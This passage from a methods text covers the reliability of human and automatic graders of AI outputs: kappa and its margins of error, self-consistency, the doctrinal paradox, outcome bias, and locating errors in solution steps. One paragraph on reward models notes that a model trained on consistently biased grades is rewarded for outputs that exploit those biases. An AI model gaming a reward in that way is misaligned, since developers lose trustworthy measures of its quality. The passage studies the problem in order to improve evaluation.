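Real graders break these assumptions in several ways. If their accuracies differ, κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1), so a κ of 0.80 could come from one perfect grader and one who is right 90% of the time, and κ alone would not reveal which is which. The conversion from κ to accuracy also fails badly when one label is rare. When one step in a hundred is wrong, the 95% accurate graders in Gwet's example have a κ of 0.14, which the formula would convert to an accuracy of 69%. Graders may also be better at recognizing sound steps than at catching bad ones, in which case no single accuracy describes them.

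Shared mistakes are the most harmful because they make the labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose each grader is right on 90% of items, but half of the mistakes are on items that every grader gets wrong, such as a false symmetry argument. The graders' κ is then 0.81, "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, and the formula would put their accuracy at 95%. A majority of three is right on only 94.2% of items, compared with 97.2% if all the mistakes were independent, and adding more graders who share these mistakes could not raise its accuracy above 95%.

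Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, likewise explains that pooling automatic judges averages out random errors but leaves any preference they share, such as favouring whichever response comes first. Comparing two judges with the same preference would not reveal it, but swapping the order of the responses does, because the judge then picks the other response.

### Random and systematic disagreement

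Two sets of labels with the same kappa can differ greatly in how much they harm a model trained on them. Reidsma and Carletta showed this in 2008 with a simulation in which, unlike in ordinary grading, they knew the correct labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, and then corrupted the labels to imitate human graders. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption and eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label.

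When the simulated graders made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappas. The mistakes had no pattern for it to learn, so it often gave the right label where the grader had given a wrong one. A developer who saw only the corrupted labels would have underestimated the network's performance.

When the graders overused one label, measured performance was instead higher than real performance once kappa fell low enough. The network learned to overuse the label too, and its errors could then match the corrupted test labels and be scored as correct. With a very strong relationship between feature and label, this overestimate began at a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong relationship, it began in the range that researchers usually tolerate. With a weak one, it could begin above 0.8, so no kappa threshold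 would have protected the developer in every case.

The simulation has only one feature and a simple kind of bias, so its exact turning points don't carry over to labels for AI outputs, but the mechanism probably does. If graders tend to accept steps written in confident prose, a model trained on their labels can learn to prefer confident prose, and this preference will raise its score on a test set labelled by the same people.

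Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two graders disagree and testing whether one grader's label predicts the other's. If it does, this suggests a pattern in the disagreement. The test can't work for yes/no labels, because every disagreement pairs a "yes" with a "no", but the direction of the disagreements is still informative. In the example of 1,000 steps, κ was nearly the same whether the disputed errors were split evenly between the graders or all marked by grader A, but in the second case the graders are clearly applying different standards. Their standards may also differ when the split is even, for example if A is stricter about algebra and B about missing justifications.

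Systematic errors shared by all graders produce no disagreement to examine. In a 2025 position paper, Thomas and colleagues argued that high agreement can mask shallow labels, encourage premature consensus and hide reasonable alternative readings, but they did not estimate how often it misleads in these ways. In step grading, two hurried graders could easily skip reading the steps, accept every step of a solution whose final answer matches the key and reject every step of the others, and their step labels would still have a κ of 1.

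One of the cases they describe shows how a study can pass a threshold without any improvement in the graders' independent judgements. Expert graders of factual consistency had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.486 when they worked alone and 0.851, which is "excellent" in Thomas and colleagues' table, after they discussed their disagreements. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the second figure mainly measures how often the discussion ended in agreement, so only the first can be compared with a threshold for independent graders.

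In another of their cases, asking raters to choose the better of two short answers from a reading test, instead of assigning each answer to a category, raised alpha from 0.66 to 0.80. The first value is just below Krippendorff's lower limit and the second is at his upper one. Accuracy also rose by 13%, which is better evidence for the new method than the rise in alpha.

### Sample size and margins of error

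A coefficient from a sample has a margin of error, which researchers often leave out. McHugh gives an approximate standard error for kappa:

SE = √[pₒ(1 − pₒ)/(n(1 − pₑ)²)]

For the 100 final answers in the earlier example, pₒ = 0.90 and pₑ = 0.50, so the standard error is 0.06. The 95% interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.06, or roughly 0.68 to 0.92. The true value could be barely above Krippendorff's lower limit or well into "almost perfect". Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 550 answers. McHugh recommends at least 30 comparisons, but with 30 balanced items the interval around 0.80 would extend down to 0.59, which is inadequate on McHugh's scale.

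Raw agreement directly measures how often graders agreed on the sample, but researchers normally want to know how often the graders would agree on other outputs. A confidence interval is useful for that reason, although McHugh sees little need for one, calling raw agreement a direct measure. For 90 matches out of 100, a standard interval runs from about 83% to 94%.

Rare labels make kappa much less precise. The 1,000 steps in the earlier example also had 90% raw agreement, but pₑ was 0.82, so the formula gives an interval of about 0.34 to 0.55. The estimate of kappa from those 1,000 steps is therefore only slightly more precise than one from 100 balanced answers.

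Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula treats every step as independent evidence. Steps from one solution share a topic, a writing style and often an assumption. If two graders disagree about an assumption in step 2, they may also disagree about each later step that uses it. Uesato and colleagues' convention guarantees this dependence, because it counts every step after the first major mistake as incorrect.

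If the 1,000 steps came from 100 solutions of ten steps each, and disagreements within a solution had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The sample would then be equivalent to about 360 independent steps, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.27 to 0.62.

Researchers can get a more honest interval without guessing this correlation by resampling whole solutions:

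1. Draw 100 solutions at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the steps of each drawn solution, with both graders' labels, and calculate kappa.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the sample contains several solutions to the same problem, it is safer to resample problems than solutions, because a misleading problem can cause the same disagreement between graders on every solution to it. Neither method accounts for the choice of graders. Even if two people label 10,000 steps, we may learn little about how a third person would label them.

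Koo and Li recommend comparing the whole confidence interval, rather than the estimate alone, with the reliability bands. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 falls in the "excellent" band, but its interval runs from 0.879 to 0.965, so they describe the reliability as good to excellent. The same rule would help with kappa. A team that needs a κ of at least 0.667 should check that the lower end of its interval is above 0.667.

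### Graders' consistency with themselves

Graders also disagree with their own earlier labels. McHugh cites a study of bone-density X-rays in which the reliability of people's repeated readings ranged from 0.15 to 0.90. To measure self-consistency, a researcher waits long enough for the grader to forget the earlier labels, then gives the grader some of the same items again with those labels hidden. The researcher can then calculate the usual coefficients, treating the two rounds as two graders.

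Graders' self-consistency limits how well they can agree with each other. If two graders use each label at the same rate and their momentary lapses are independent, the κ between them cannot exceed the square root of the product of their self-consistency κs, apart from sampling error. Two graders with self-consistency of 0.70 and 0.80 can reach a κ of at most √0.56, or about 0.75, so they cannot be expected to meet a threshold of 0.80 until they become more consistent.

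The comparison also helps find the cause of a low κ. Suppose two graders have a κ of 0.45 with each other. If each grader's κ with their own earlier labels is only 0.50, most of the disagreement is noise, so shorter sessions or repeated grading may help. If it is 0.90, the graders are consistently applying different standards, and the instructions need attention. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks of generated text have no self-consistency data for their human graders, so readers of those benchmarks cannot tell these cases apart.

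Haldar and Hockenmaier measured the self-consistency of automatic judges by running three open-weight language models three times each with the same prompt and settings. When the judges decided whether summaries were factually consistent with an article, alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the judges compared chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the conversations. Stronger models have since replaced these judges, so the figures give a reason to test current judges but don't estimate how consistent they would be.

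A developer can make a judge repeat itself by turning off random sampling, the process by which a model picks among likely next words. This did not make the judges more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen 3's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries) was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% on average for a single run with sampling, and 80.6% when the majority of three runs decided. The majority verdict was also the most accurate for the other two models. A judge can make the same mistake on every run, so self-consistency sets a limit on agreement but doesn't establish accuracy.

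### Matching people's agreement with each other

An alternative standard for automatic judges has no fixed threshold and counts a judge as good enough if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. This is appealing because if two competent people agree on only 70% of the items, nobody can expect a judge to match both of them 95% of the time. The judge in Zhou and colleagues' study of agents' errors met this standard.

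The standard works well when everyone's mistakes are independent and the labels are balanced. Two people who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of items, and a judge that is also 80% accurate agrees with each of them at the same rate. A perfect judge would agree with each person on 80% of items, so human agreement is not a ceiling, though some researchers treat it as one.

A judge's agreement with people must be measured in the same way as people's agreement with each other. If a judge and three such people are each 80% accurate, the judge agrees with the people's majority label about 74% of the time. This is six points higher than the 68% agreement between individuals because the majority label is more accurate than one person's. The difference can look like an improvement on human grading, even though the judge is no more accurate than any of the people.

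The standard can be almost worthless when it uses raw agreement and one label is rare. In the example of 1,000 steps, a program that accepts every step without reading it would agree with each grader on 90% of them, as often as the graders agree with each other, but it would find no errors. Its κ with either grader would be 0, compared with 0.44 between the graders.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon, Reichart and Dror turned the standard into a statistical test. It requires at least three human graders and works as follows:

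1. Set one person aside. For each item, check whether that person or the judge comes closer to the remaining people's labels, counting a tie in favour of both.
2. Calculate how often the person did at least as well as the judge, and how often the judge did at least as well as the person.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε. If the person's rate is 90% and ε is 0.2, the judge's rate must be demonstrably above 70%.
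4. Repeat this with each person set aside. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the judge would replace experts and 0.1 when it would replace crowd workers, because experts' time is worth more. Their test improves on comparing two averages because it accounts for sampling error and requires the researcher to state how much loss of quality is acceptable. Because of this allowance, a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

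The test also has the other weaknesses of the human standard. If three people marked errors at the same rates and with the same overlaps as the two in the step example, and the researcher scored by simple matching, the program that accepts everything would score exactly as well as each person. It would therefore pass, given enough steps. Scoring only the steps that someone marked as an error would expose it. A judge can also pass because it shares the graders' bias, and comparing it with those graders cannot reveal this.

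The standard also depends on how closely the human graders agree. Haldar and Hockenmaier recount that for SummEval, a collection of graded summaries, the agreement coefficient among experts was 0.413 in the first round of grading and 0.713 in the second. A judge that agreed with experts at 0.5 would pass by the first figure and fail by the second. It makes more sense to require that human agreement be good enough for the purpose before requiring a judge to match it.

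### Choosing a threshold for a purpose

Whether agreement is good enough depends on how the assessment will be used, according to the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*. The same graders of AI outputs can therefore agree well enough for one use but not for another.

Ranking models by their pass rates tolerates a good deal of random grading error. Under the assumptions of the accuracy formula, mistakes shrink the difference between two models' pass rates by a factor of 2a − 1, which is √κ. A true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7.7 points when κ is 0.60 and 6.3 points when κ is 0.40. The better model still comes out ahead on average, and researchers can compensate for the noise by grading about 1/κ times as many items, or 2.5 times as many when κ is 0.40. This works only if graders make mistakes at the same rates for both models. If they are more lenient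 with long answers and one model writes longer answers, grading more items will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Checking the error rate separately for each model is therefore more useful than raising an overall kappa from 0.7 to 0.8.

Labels used to train a reward model need a different check. A reward model learns from human grades to score outputs, and developers then train a second model to produce outputs that score well. Reidsma and Carletta's results suggest that a reward model with enough data can average out graders' random mistakes but will learn their consistent ones. Training then rewards the second model for outputs that exploit those consistent mistakes. A small, consistent tendency to accept unsupported steps should therefore worry a developer more than a larger amount of random disagreement, even though the random disagreement lowers kappa more.

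Individual labels need to be most accurate when they are used to report a rare safety failure. If one run in a hundred contains a serious violation, a grader who is 95% accurate on both violations and harmless runs raises mostly false alarms, as in Gwet's example of rare errors. Out of 10,000 runs, the grader would flag 590, giving a measured failure rate of 5.9% instead of 1%. For nine out of ten flags to be correct while the grader still catches 95% of violations, the grader could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in a thousand. A kappa threshold doesn't specify this limit, so a report of the failure rate should state false alarms and missed failures separately.

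Having a second grader check only the flagged runs is more useful here than having everyone grade everything twice. If the second grader is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, checking the 590 flagged runs leaves about 90 real violations and 25 false alarms, which raises the share of correct flags from 16% to 78%. But the two graders together miss about ten violations, and finding those requires someone to grade a sample of the runs that the first grader passed.

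Final answers and steps need separate thresholds even when the purpose is the same. For short answers with a clear key, it is reasonable to require near-perfect agreement and to check any disagreement for an ambiguous question or a mistake in the key. A κ of 0.80 on balanced answers corresponds to 94.7% accuracy, so about one answer in nineteen gets the wrong label.

Graders need to be more accurate on each step when the goal is to judge whether a whole argument holds. If mistakes were independent, a grader who was right on 94.7% of steps would label every step of a ten-step solution correctly only 58% of the time. Getting 95% of such solutions entirely right would require 99.5% accuracy per step, equivalent to a κ of about 0.98 on balanced labels. Much lower accuracy would be enough for other uses, such as estimating how common errors are. Because errors are usually rare among steps, a threshold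 for steps should also cover agreement on the "error" label itself, with a confidence interval calculated by resampling whole solutions.

Combining the labels for the 100 answers and 1,000 steps from the earlier examples gives a κ of 0.58, which hides the difference between the κ of 0.80 for answers and 0.44 for steps.

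## Why agreement on the answer does not imply agreement on the steps

The κ values of 0.80 for answers and 0.44 for steps come from invented numbers. Real graders can produce a similar gap when they reach the same verdict on a solution but object to different parts of it.

### What a shared verdict implies about the steps

Suppose that graders call a solution sound only if every step is sound. Grader A rejects only step 1 of a two-step solution, and grader B rejects only step 2. Both call the solution unsound, yet they agree on neither step. If the solution had ten steps and the graders had the same two complaints, they would agree on the other eight steps but still have no error in common.

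Graders who agree that a final answer is right may still disagree about the steps, because a bad argument can end in a right answer. For example, graders A and B both accepted 25 as the area of the rectangle but disagreed about the symmetry argument. Agreement that a solution is sound does imply agreement on the steps, because each grader must have accepted every one.

| The two graders' verdicts | What follows about the steps |
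|---|---|
| Both call the solution sound | They agree on every step |
| One calls it sound, the other unsound | They disagree on each step that one of them rejected |
| Both call it unsound | Each rejected at least one step, but perhaps not the same one |
| Both call the final answer right | Nothing |

Agreement on the verdict should therefore be a fair guide to agreement on the steps when problems are easy and graders accept most solutions. On hard problems, where graders reject most solutions, they should agree that there is an error much more often than they agree on where it is. This prediction can be tested on both ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with marked errors, and How2Everything, which covers how-to instructions.

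In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, an early test from physics, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked language models to solve questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, in numbered steps. In a pilot study, six people independently graded 18 of the solutions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on exactly which step contained it. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised the last figure to 64.3%.

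The 18 solutions covered only six questions, so one confusing question could have changed these figures substantially. The graders were also still working out what counted as an error. But the main study had the same pattern. Physicists labelled 174 solutions, and two language models separately labelled the same solutions by debating each one. The two sets of labels matched on the final answer for 95.6% of solutions and on whether there was any error for 79.3%. When both sets located an error, they placed it at the same step 51.4% of the time. Random choices would have matched 15.1% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.43.

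The argument from logic depends on graders following the rule that a solution is sound only if every step is sound. A grader who judges by overall impression might call a solution sound despite rejecting a minor step, so two graders could both accept the solution but disagree about that step. The rule also has to cover missing steps. If a necessary line is deleted from a proof, every remaining line may still be true, so "sound" must mean that a step follows from what came before it.

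### The doctrinal paradox

Legal scholars found a related problem in courts with several judges. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, describe a contract case in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge X** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge Y** | No | Yes | No |
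| **Judge Z** | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on each issue and applies the law to the results, but not if it votes directly on liability. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. Each judge has reasoned correctly from their own views, but the majority's views contradict each other.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the same thing can happen to any group that reasons from shared premises, and called it the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different claim, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each claim.

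Replacing the claims with the steps of a solution gives an extreme case for grading:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A** | Sound | Unsound | Sound | Unsound |
| **Grader B** | Unsound | Sound | Sound | Unsound |
| **Grader C** | Sound | Sound | Unsound | Unsound |
| **Majority** | Sound | Sound | Sound | Unsound |

The graders all reject the solution, but any two of them agree on only one step in three. A team that kept the majority label for each step would record no errors, and a model trained on those labels to find errors would learn to treat the solution as correct.

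Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that no method of combining judgements can always satisfy all of the following conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.
- It gives every person equal weight.
- It treats every claim alike, so that two claims with the same pattern of votes get the same result.
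- The group's views are also complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

A group therefore has to give something up, for example by requiring a very large majority and leaving claims that fall short undecided. List and Pettit report that for k claims, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k always produces consistent views. A ten-step solution involves eleven claims, the ten steps and the overall verdict, so a panel of eleven or fewer graders could settle a claim only by unanimous vote.

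The contradiction cannot arise if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. Graders who differ only in strictness can do this, because a stricter grader rejects everything a more lenient one rejects. If two such graders both reject a solution, they must agree on at least one error. The contradiction comes from graders who are strict about different things, such as one who looks for algebraic slips and another who looks for missing justifications.

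The comparison with courts is imperfect. The paradox requires at least three judges, whose views the court must combine into one ruling. Measuring agreement doesn't require combining views, and even two graders can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about every error. Legal doctrine also specifies the issues in advance, whereas the designer of a grading scheme decides where each step begins and ends. Steps can also depend on one another, but List and Pettit's solution of voting only on the premises requires every combination of answers to those premises to be possible.

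The verdict on liability corresponds to the soundness of the whole solution rather than the correctness of the final answer, because graders derive soundness from their views of the steps but can check the final answer without reading them.

The kind of grade determines whether disagreement about reasons matters. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) distinguished judgements from preferences. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong, but if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one of them is wrong and both have reason to reconsider. Graders can reasonably prefer the same chatbot reply for different reasons. But if they disagree about step 2 of a proof, someone has made a mistake or they have different standards for what counts as a proof.

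### How small disagreements add up

Even graders who agree on nearly every step often disagree somewhere in a long solution. If they agree on each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, they agree on all n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% agreement per step, they agree on every step in 60% of ten-step solutions, 36% of twenty-step solutions and 8% of fifty-step solutions.

Disagreements are unlikely to be independent. If they are concentrated in a few solutions, complete agreement is more common. Suppose that half the solutions are easy and graders agree on 99% of their steps, while the other half are hard and graders agree on 91%. The average is still 95%, but complete agreement on fifty-step solutions rises from 8% to 31%. At the extreme, the graders disagree about every step in 5% of solutions and about none in the rest:

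| Steps in each solution | Independent disagreements | Half easy, half hard | All disagreements in 5% of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 48% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 31% | 95% |

Disagreements could also be spread more evenly across solutions than chance would produce. If no ten-step solution contained more than one disagreement, graders who agreed on 95% of steps would agree completely on only half of the solutions. The same per-step rate is therefore compatible with a wide range of rates of complete agreement, and to report complete agreement, a study has to count it directly.

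A similar count shows how much agreement depends on location. Suppose two graders each decide whether 100 solutions are sound and, if not, name one faulty step:

| Graders' decisions | Solutions | Same verdict? | Same verdict and location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| One accepts, one rejects | 10 | No | No |
| Both reject and name the same step | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Both reject and name different steps | 20 | Yes | No |
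| **Agreement** | **100** | **90%** | **70%** |

Even 70% overstates the graders' ability to locate errors, because in 45 of the 70 matches neither grader found an error. Of the 45 solutions that both graders rejected, they named the same step in 25, or 56%.

The 70% figure also depends on the difficulty of the problems. Suppose the graders still give the same verdict on 90 solutions and name the same step in 56% of the solutions they both reject. If they both accept 80 and both reject 10, their agreement on verdict and error location is 86%. If they both accept 10 and both reject 80, it is 54%. It is better to report the 56% separately, because it is the same in both cases.

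### Different evidence for answers and steps

Graders can usually compare a final answer with a reference answer, which is quick and leaves little room for opinion, but the reference may itself be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. The reference answer to one question about metal fatigue assumed a maximum of 10⁷ loading cycles, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose 10⁶ would be marked wrong despite reasoning correctly. Graders who rely on the same faulty reference will agree on the same wrong grade.

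Graders rarely have a reference to check a step against. Another solution to the same problem may take a different route, so a step that doesn't appear in it could still be good. Graders have to decide how much justification a step needs and which routes are acceptable, and reasonable people decide these things differently.

Two recent studies have nearly opposite rules about missing justification. Yeadon and colleagues told graders not to mark a plausible claim as false just because its proof was incomplete. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, deleted essential steps from correct solutions and counted a grader as wrong for giving the result full marks. Grader A's acceptance of the symmetry argument would probably be correct in Yeadon's physics study and a mistake in Sun and Yeo's.

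Sun and colleagues' results suggest that people often fill such gaps without noticing. They recruited 195 adults in the United States to solve and grade school-level mathematics problems. In some solutions, the answer followed from the reasoning, but the reasoning had a missing premise, shuffled steps, a deleted step or a circular argument. Participants correctly gave less than full marks to 74.5% of these flawed solutions, but their accuracy was close to chance when a step had been deleted.

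Graders can also disagree about solutions that start with one method and abandon it for another when it fails. In the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, these abandoned attempts were the largest source of disagreement. The researchers decided that trying and dropping an approach is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. They also asked for the first false step instead of the step most responsible for the final answer, because judging responsibility would add another, less reliable judgement.

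The question a grader asks about a solution can change nearly every label. Yeadon and colleagues' collection includes 24 solutions with a correct final answer and at least one false step. Eight of the errors were in exploratory work or in steps that the solution later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. A grader who asks whether every step is true should reject all 24, while one who asks whether the answer has adequate support might reject only two.

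One of those two solutions was for a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge would raise or lower a resonance frequency. The model's answer was "down" on the grounds that the amplitude would decrease, but amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The answer was correct by luck, because the mute's added mass does lower the frequency.

Harmless errors may be common in long solutions. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps led to which conclusions in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About 89% of the erroneous steps never contributed to a conclusion. Language models did the tracing, and two of them produced almost the same figure, but both could be wrong, just as human graders who agree can be.

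### Outcome bias

Knowing how something turned out can change people's opinion of how someone did it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this by describing decisions whose risks were known in advance and varying only the result. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated several such decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating for this one was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

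Across the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a good outcome. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings after good outcomes, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcome.

The original experiment had only twenty students, but its result has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The groups' ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, more than in the original experiment. Among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was 0.64. Students in the original experiment saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the bias look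 smaller.

Experts reviewing work in their own field show the bias too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

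Grading a trainee doctor's diagnosis is somewhat like grading the steps of a solution. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors grade trainees who had failed to consider a second possible illness. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 6 is a pass, the average grade was 6.26 if the patient recovered and 5.25 if the missed illness caused harm, so the same reasoning passed or failed on average depending on the outcome. They also describe an earlier study by Zwaan and colleagues, in which physicians found twice as many errors in a diagnostic process when the diagnosis was wrong.

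The size of the bias varies. *Investigators are human too*, a study of how people investigate patient-safety incidents, found it among members of the public, healthcare professionals and experts, but some of the effects were small.

Outcomes can be legitimate evidence about the quality of a decision or a chain of reasoning. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, which is why their experiments gave participants all the relevant information. In medicine, a patient can die after a sensible decision. The link is tighter in mathematics, where valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false answer, so a grader who knows that the answer is wrong is right to keep looking for an error. A right answer is much weaker evidence that the steps are sound. An agent's run can be more like the medical case, because a good plan can fail when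 a website goes down.

Outcome bias can increase agreement while making the grades worse, because graders who see the same answer are biased in the same direction. Suppose two graders check solutions with right answers but flawed steps, and each independently notices the flaws in 70% of the solutions. They will agree on whether a solution is flawed 58% of the time. If knowing that the answer is right makes them so trusting that each notices flaws in only 10%, they will agree 82% of the time.

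### Hiding the answer from graders

One remedy is to withhold the result. A commentary from AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, advises against telling reviewers who classify diagnostic mistakes how the patient fared. But graders of AI outputs are less likely to notice that something is wrong if they don't have the correct answer.

Yeadon and colleagues measured this trade-off with eight automatic judges. Telling the judges the correct answer raised by 29.9 percentage points the share of wrong-answer solutions in which they reported an error. For the 24 solutions with right answers but false steps, the share fell by 8.3 points (95% interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0), so it is unclear whether the answer made the judges worse or had no effect.

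Much of the apparent benefit of showing judges the correct answer can come from their checking the final answer instead of the argument. Balanced accuracy, which here weights flawed and sound solutions equally, rose from 0.637 to 0.796 when the judges knew the answer. A program that rejected a solution only if its final answer differed from the reference would have scored 0.888, without finding any of the false steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

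A second experiment changed only the supposed correct answer and kept the solutions the same. When seven of the judges were told that a solution's wrong answer was right, they reported errors 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact first error without being given an answer. The judges accepted 98 of these solutions when given the false answer, compared with two when given the true one. When sound solutions came with a wrong reference answer, the judges reported errors 58.0 points more often, and in 82.9% of the newly rejected cases they blamed a correct step before the conclusion.

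People may be less easily swayed. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, participants correctly judged 83.1% of sound solutions, 80.3% of solutions with wrong reasoning and a wrong answer, and 74.5% of solutions with wrong reasoning and a correct answer. The drop between the two flawed sets is modest, and part of it may come from differences in the kinds of flaw, since the researchers created the two sets differently. GPT-5 correctly judged only 51.6% of the solutions with wrong reasoning and a correct answer, although newer models did better and Claude Fable 5 reached 83.4%. The effect size for Yeadon and colleagues' judges is therefore a poor estimate for human graders, particularly experts working on hard problems.

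Hiding the reference answer is also only a partial remedy, because the solution still shows its own answer, and a grader who can solve the problem will know whether it is right. Showing one step at a time would hide the ending, but graders would then have to judge an exploratory step without knowing whether the solution later abandons it. They would also make more separate decisions, which gives them more chances to mark a correct step as wrong.

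A better compromise is to ask for a judgement before revealing the answer and allow changes afterwards. When Yeadon and colleagues did this with their automatic judges, the judges found the exact first error in 41.8% of flawed solutions on average, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never had it. After learning the answer, the judges reported errors in 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously accepted, but in only 18.0% of the right-answer solutions whose false steps they had missed. They also withdrew some correct objections to right-answer solutions.

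Human graders could write down the first error and their reason for rejecting it before they see the answer, then record any changes separately. Agreement on the steps should be measured using the labels from before the reveal, because the answer is less likely to have influenced graders towards the same verdict. The revised labels may be better for training a model, but someone should check any objection that a grader dropped only after learning that the answer was right.

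## Finding the error in a written solution

To compare where two graders think a solution goes wrong, researchers have to divide it into steps, define what counts as an error, and decide how to label steps that follow correctly from a wrong one. These choices can change the measured agreement even if the graders' opinions stay the same.

### Cutting the text into steps

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to split it at blank lines, which language models often leave between parts of a solution. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that this made the steps in mathematical solutions too uneven to grade consistently. Some steps were only fragments, while others contained several inferences. The team removed every line break and had a language model insert new ones, so that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning. The model also altered the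 wording in fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), a study of altered logic puzzles, treated every sentence as a step. That rule is easy to apply, but about 17–19% of the steps only restated a clue or an earlier finding, which gives graders little to disagree about. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) avoided dividing text into steps by telling models how many steps their how-to instructions should have, with one sentence and one main action in each. This works only when researchers control how the model writes. Programs that divide existing text make mistakes. The one used in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits at line breaks, transition words and sentence ends, and it scored an F1 of 0.87 against solutions divided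 by hand.

Dividing a solution into finer steps tends to raise raw agreement between graders but makes it harder for them to agree exactly on where the error is. In a solution with ten paragraphs of four sentences each, if grader A objects to one sentence and grader B objects to none, raw agreement is 90% when each paragraph counts as a step and 97.5% when each sentence does. If B instead objects to the next sentence in the same paragraph, the graders identify the same step as the first error when steps are paragraphs, but different steps when they are sentences.

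### What counts as an error

Zheng and colleagues gave their graders four examples of errors: wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution holds. They encouraged graders to use their own expertise beyond this list. They did not ask them to name the type of error, because they thought errors were too hard to classify. Two graders can therefore mark the same step for unrelated reasons and still count as agreeing.

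Missing material is especially hard to locate because it has no step number. Suppose two graders notice that a proof never considers negative numbers. One might mark the step where that case should have appeared, and the other the line that declares the proof complete. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave graders a rule for this in *Hard2Verify*, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to olympiad problems. If the whole proof omits a case, graders mark its last step. If the proof of an intermediate result omits a case, they mark the step that states the result and every later step that depends on it. The rule removes disagreements about where to record a gap, but it doesn't help graders notice one.

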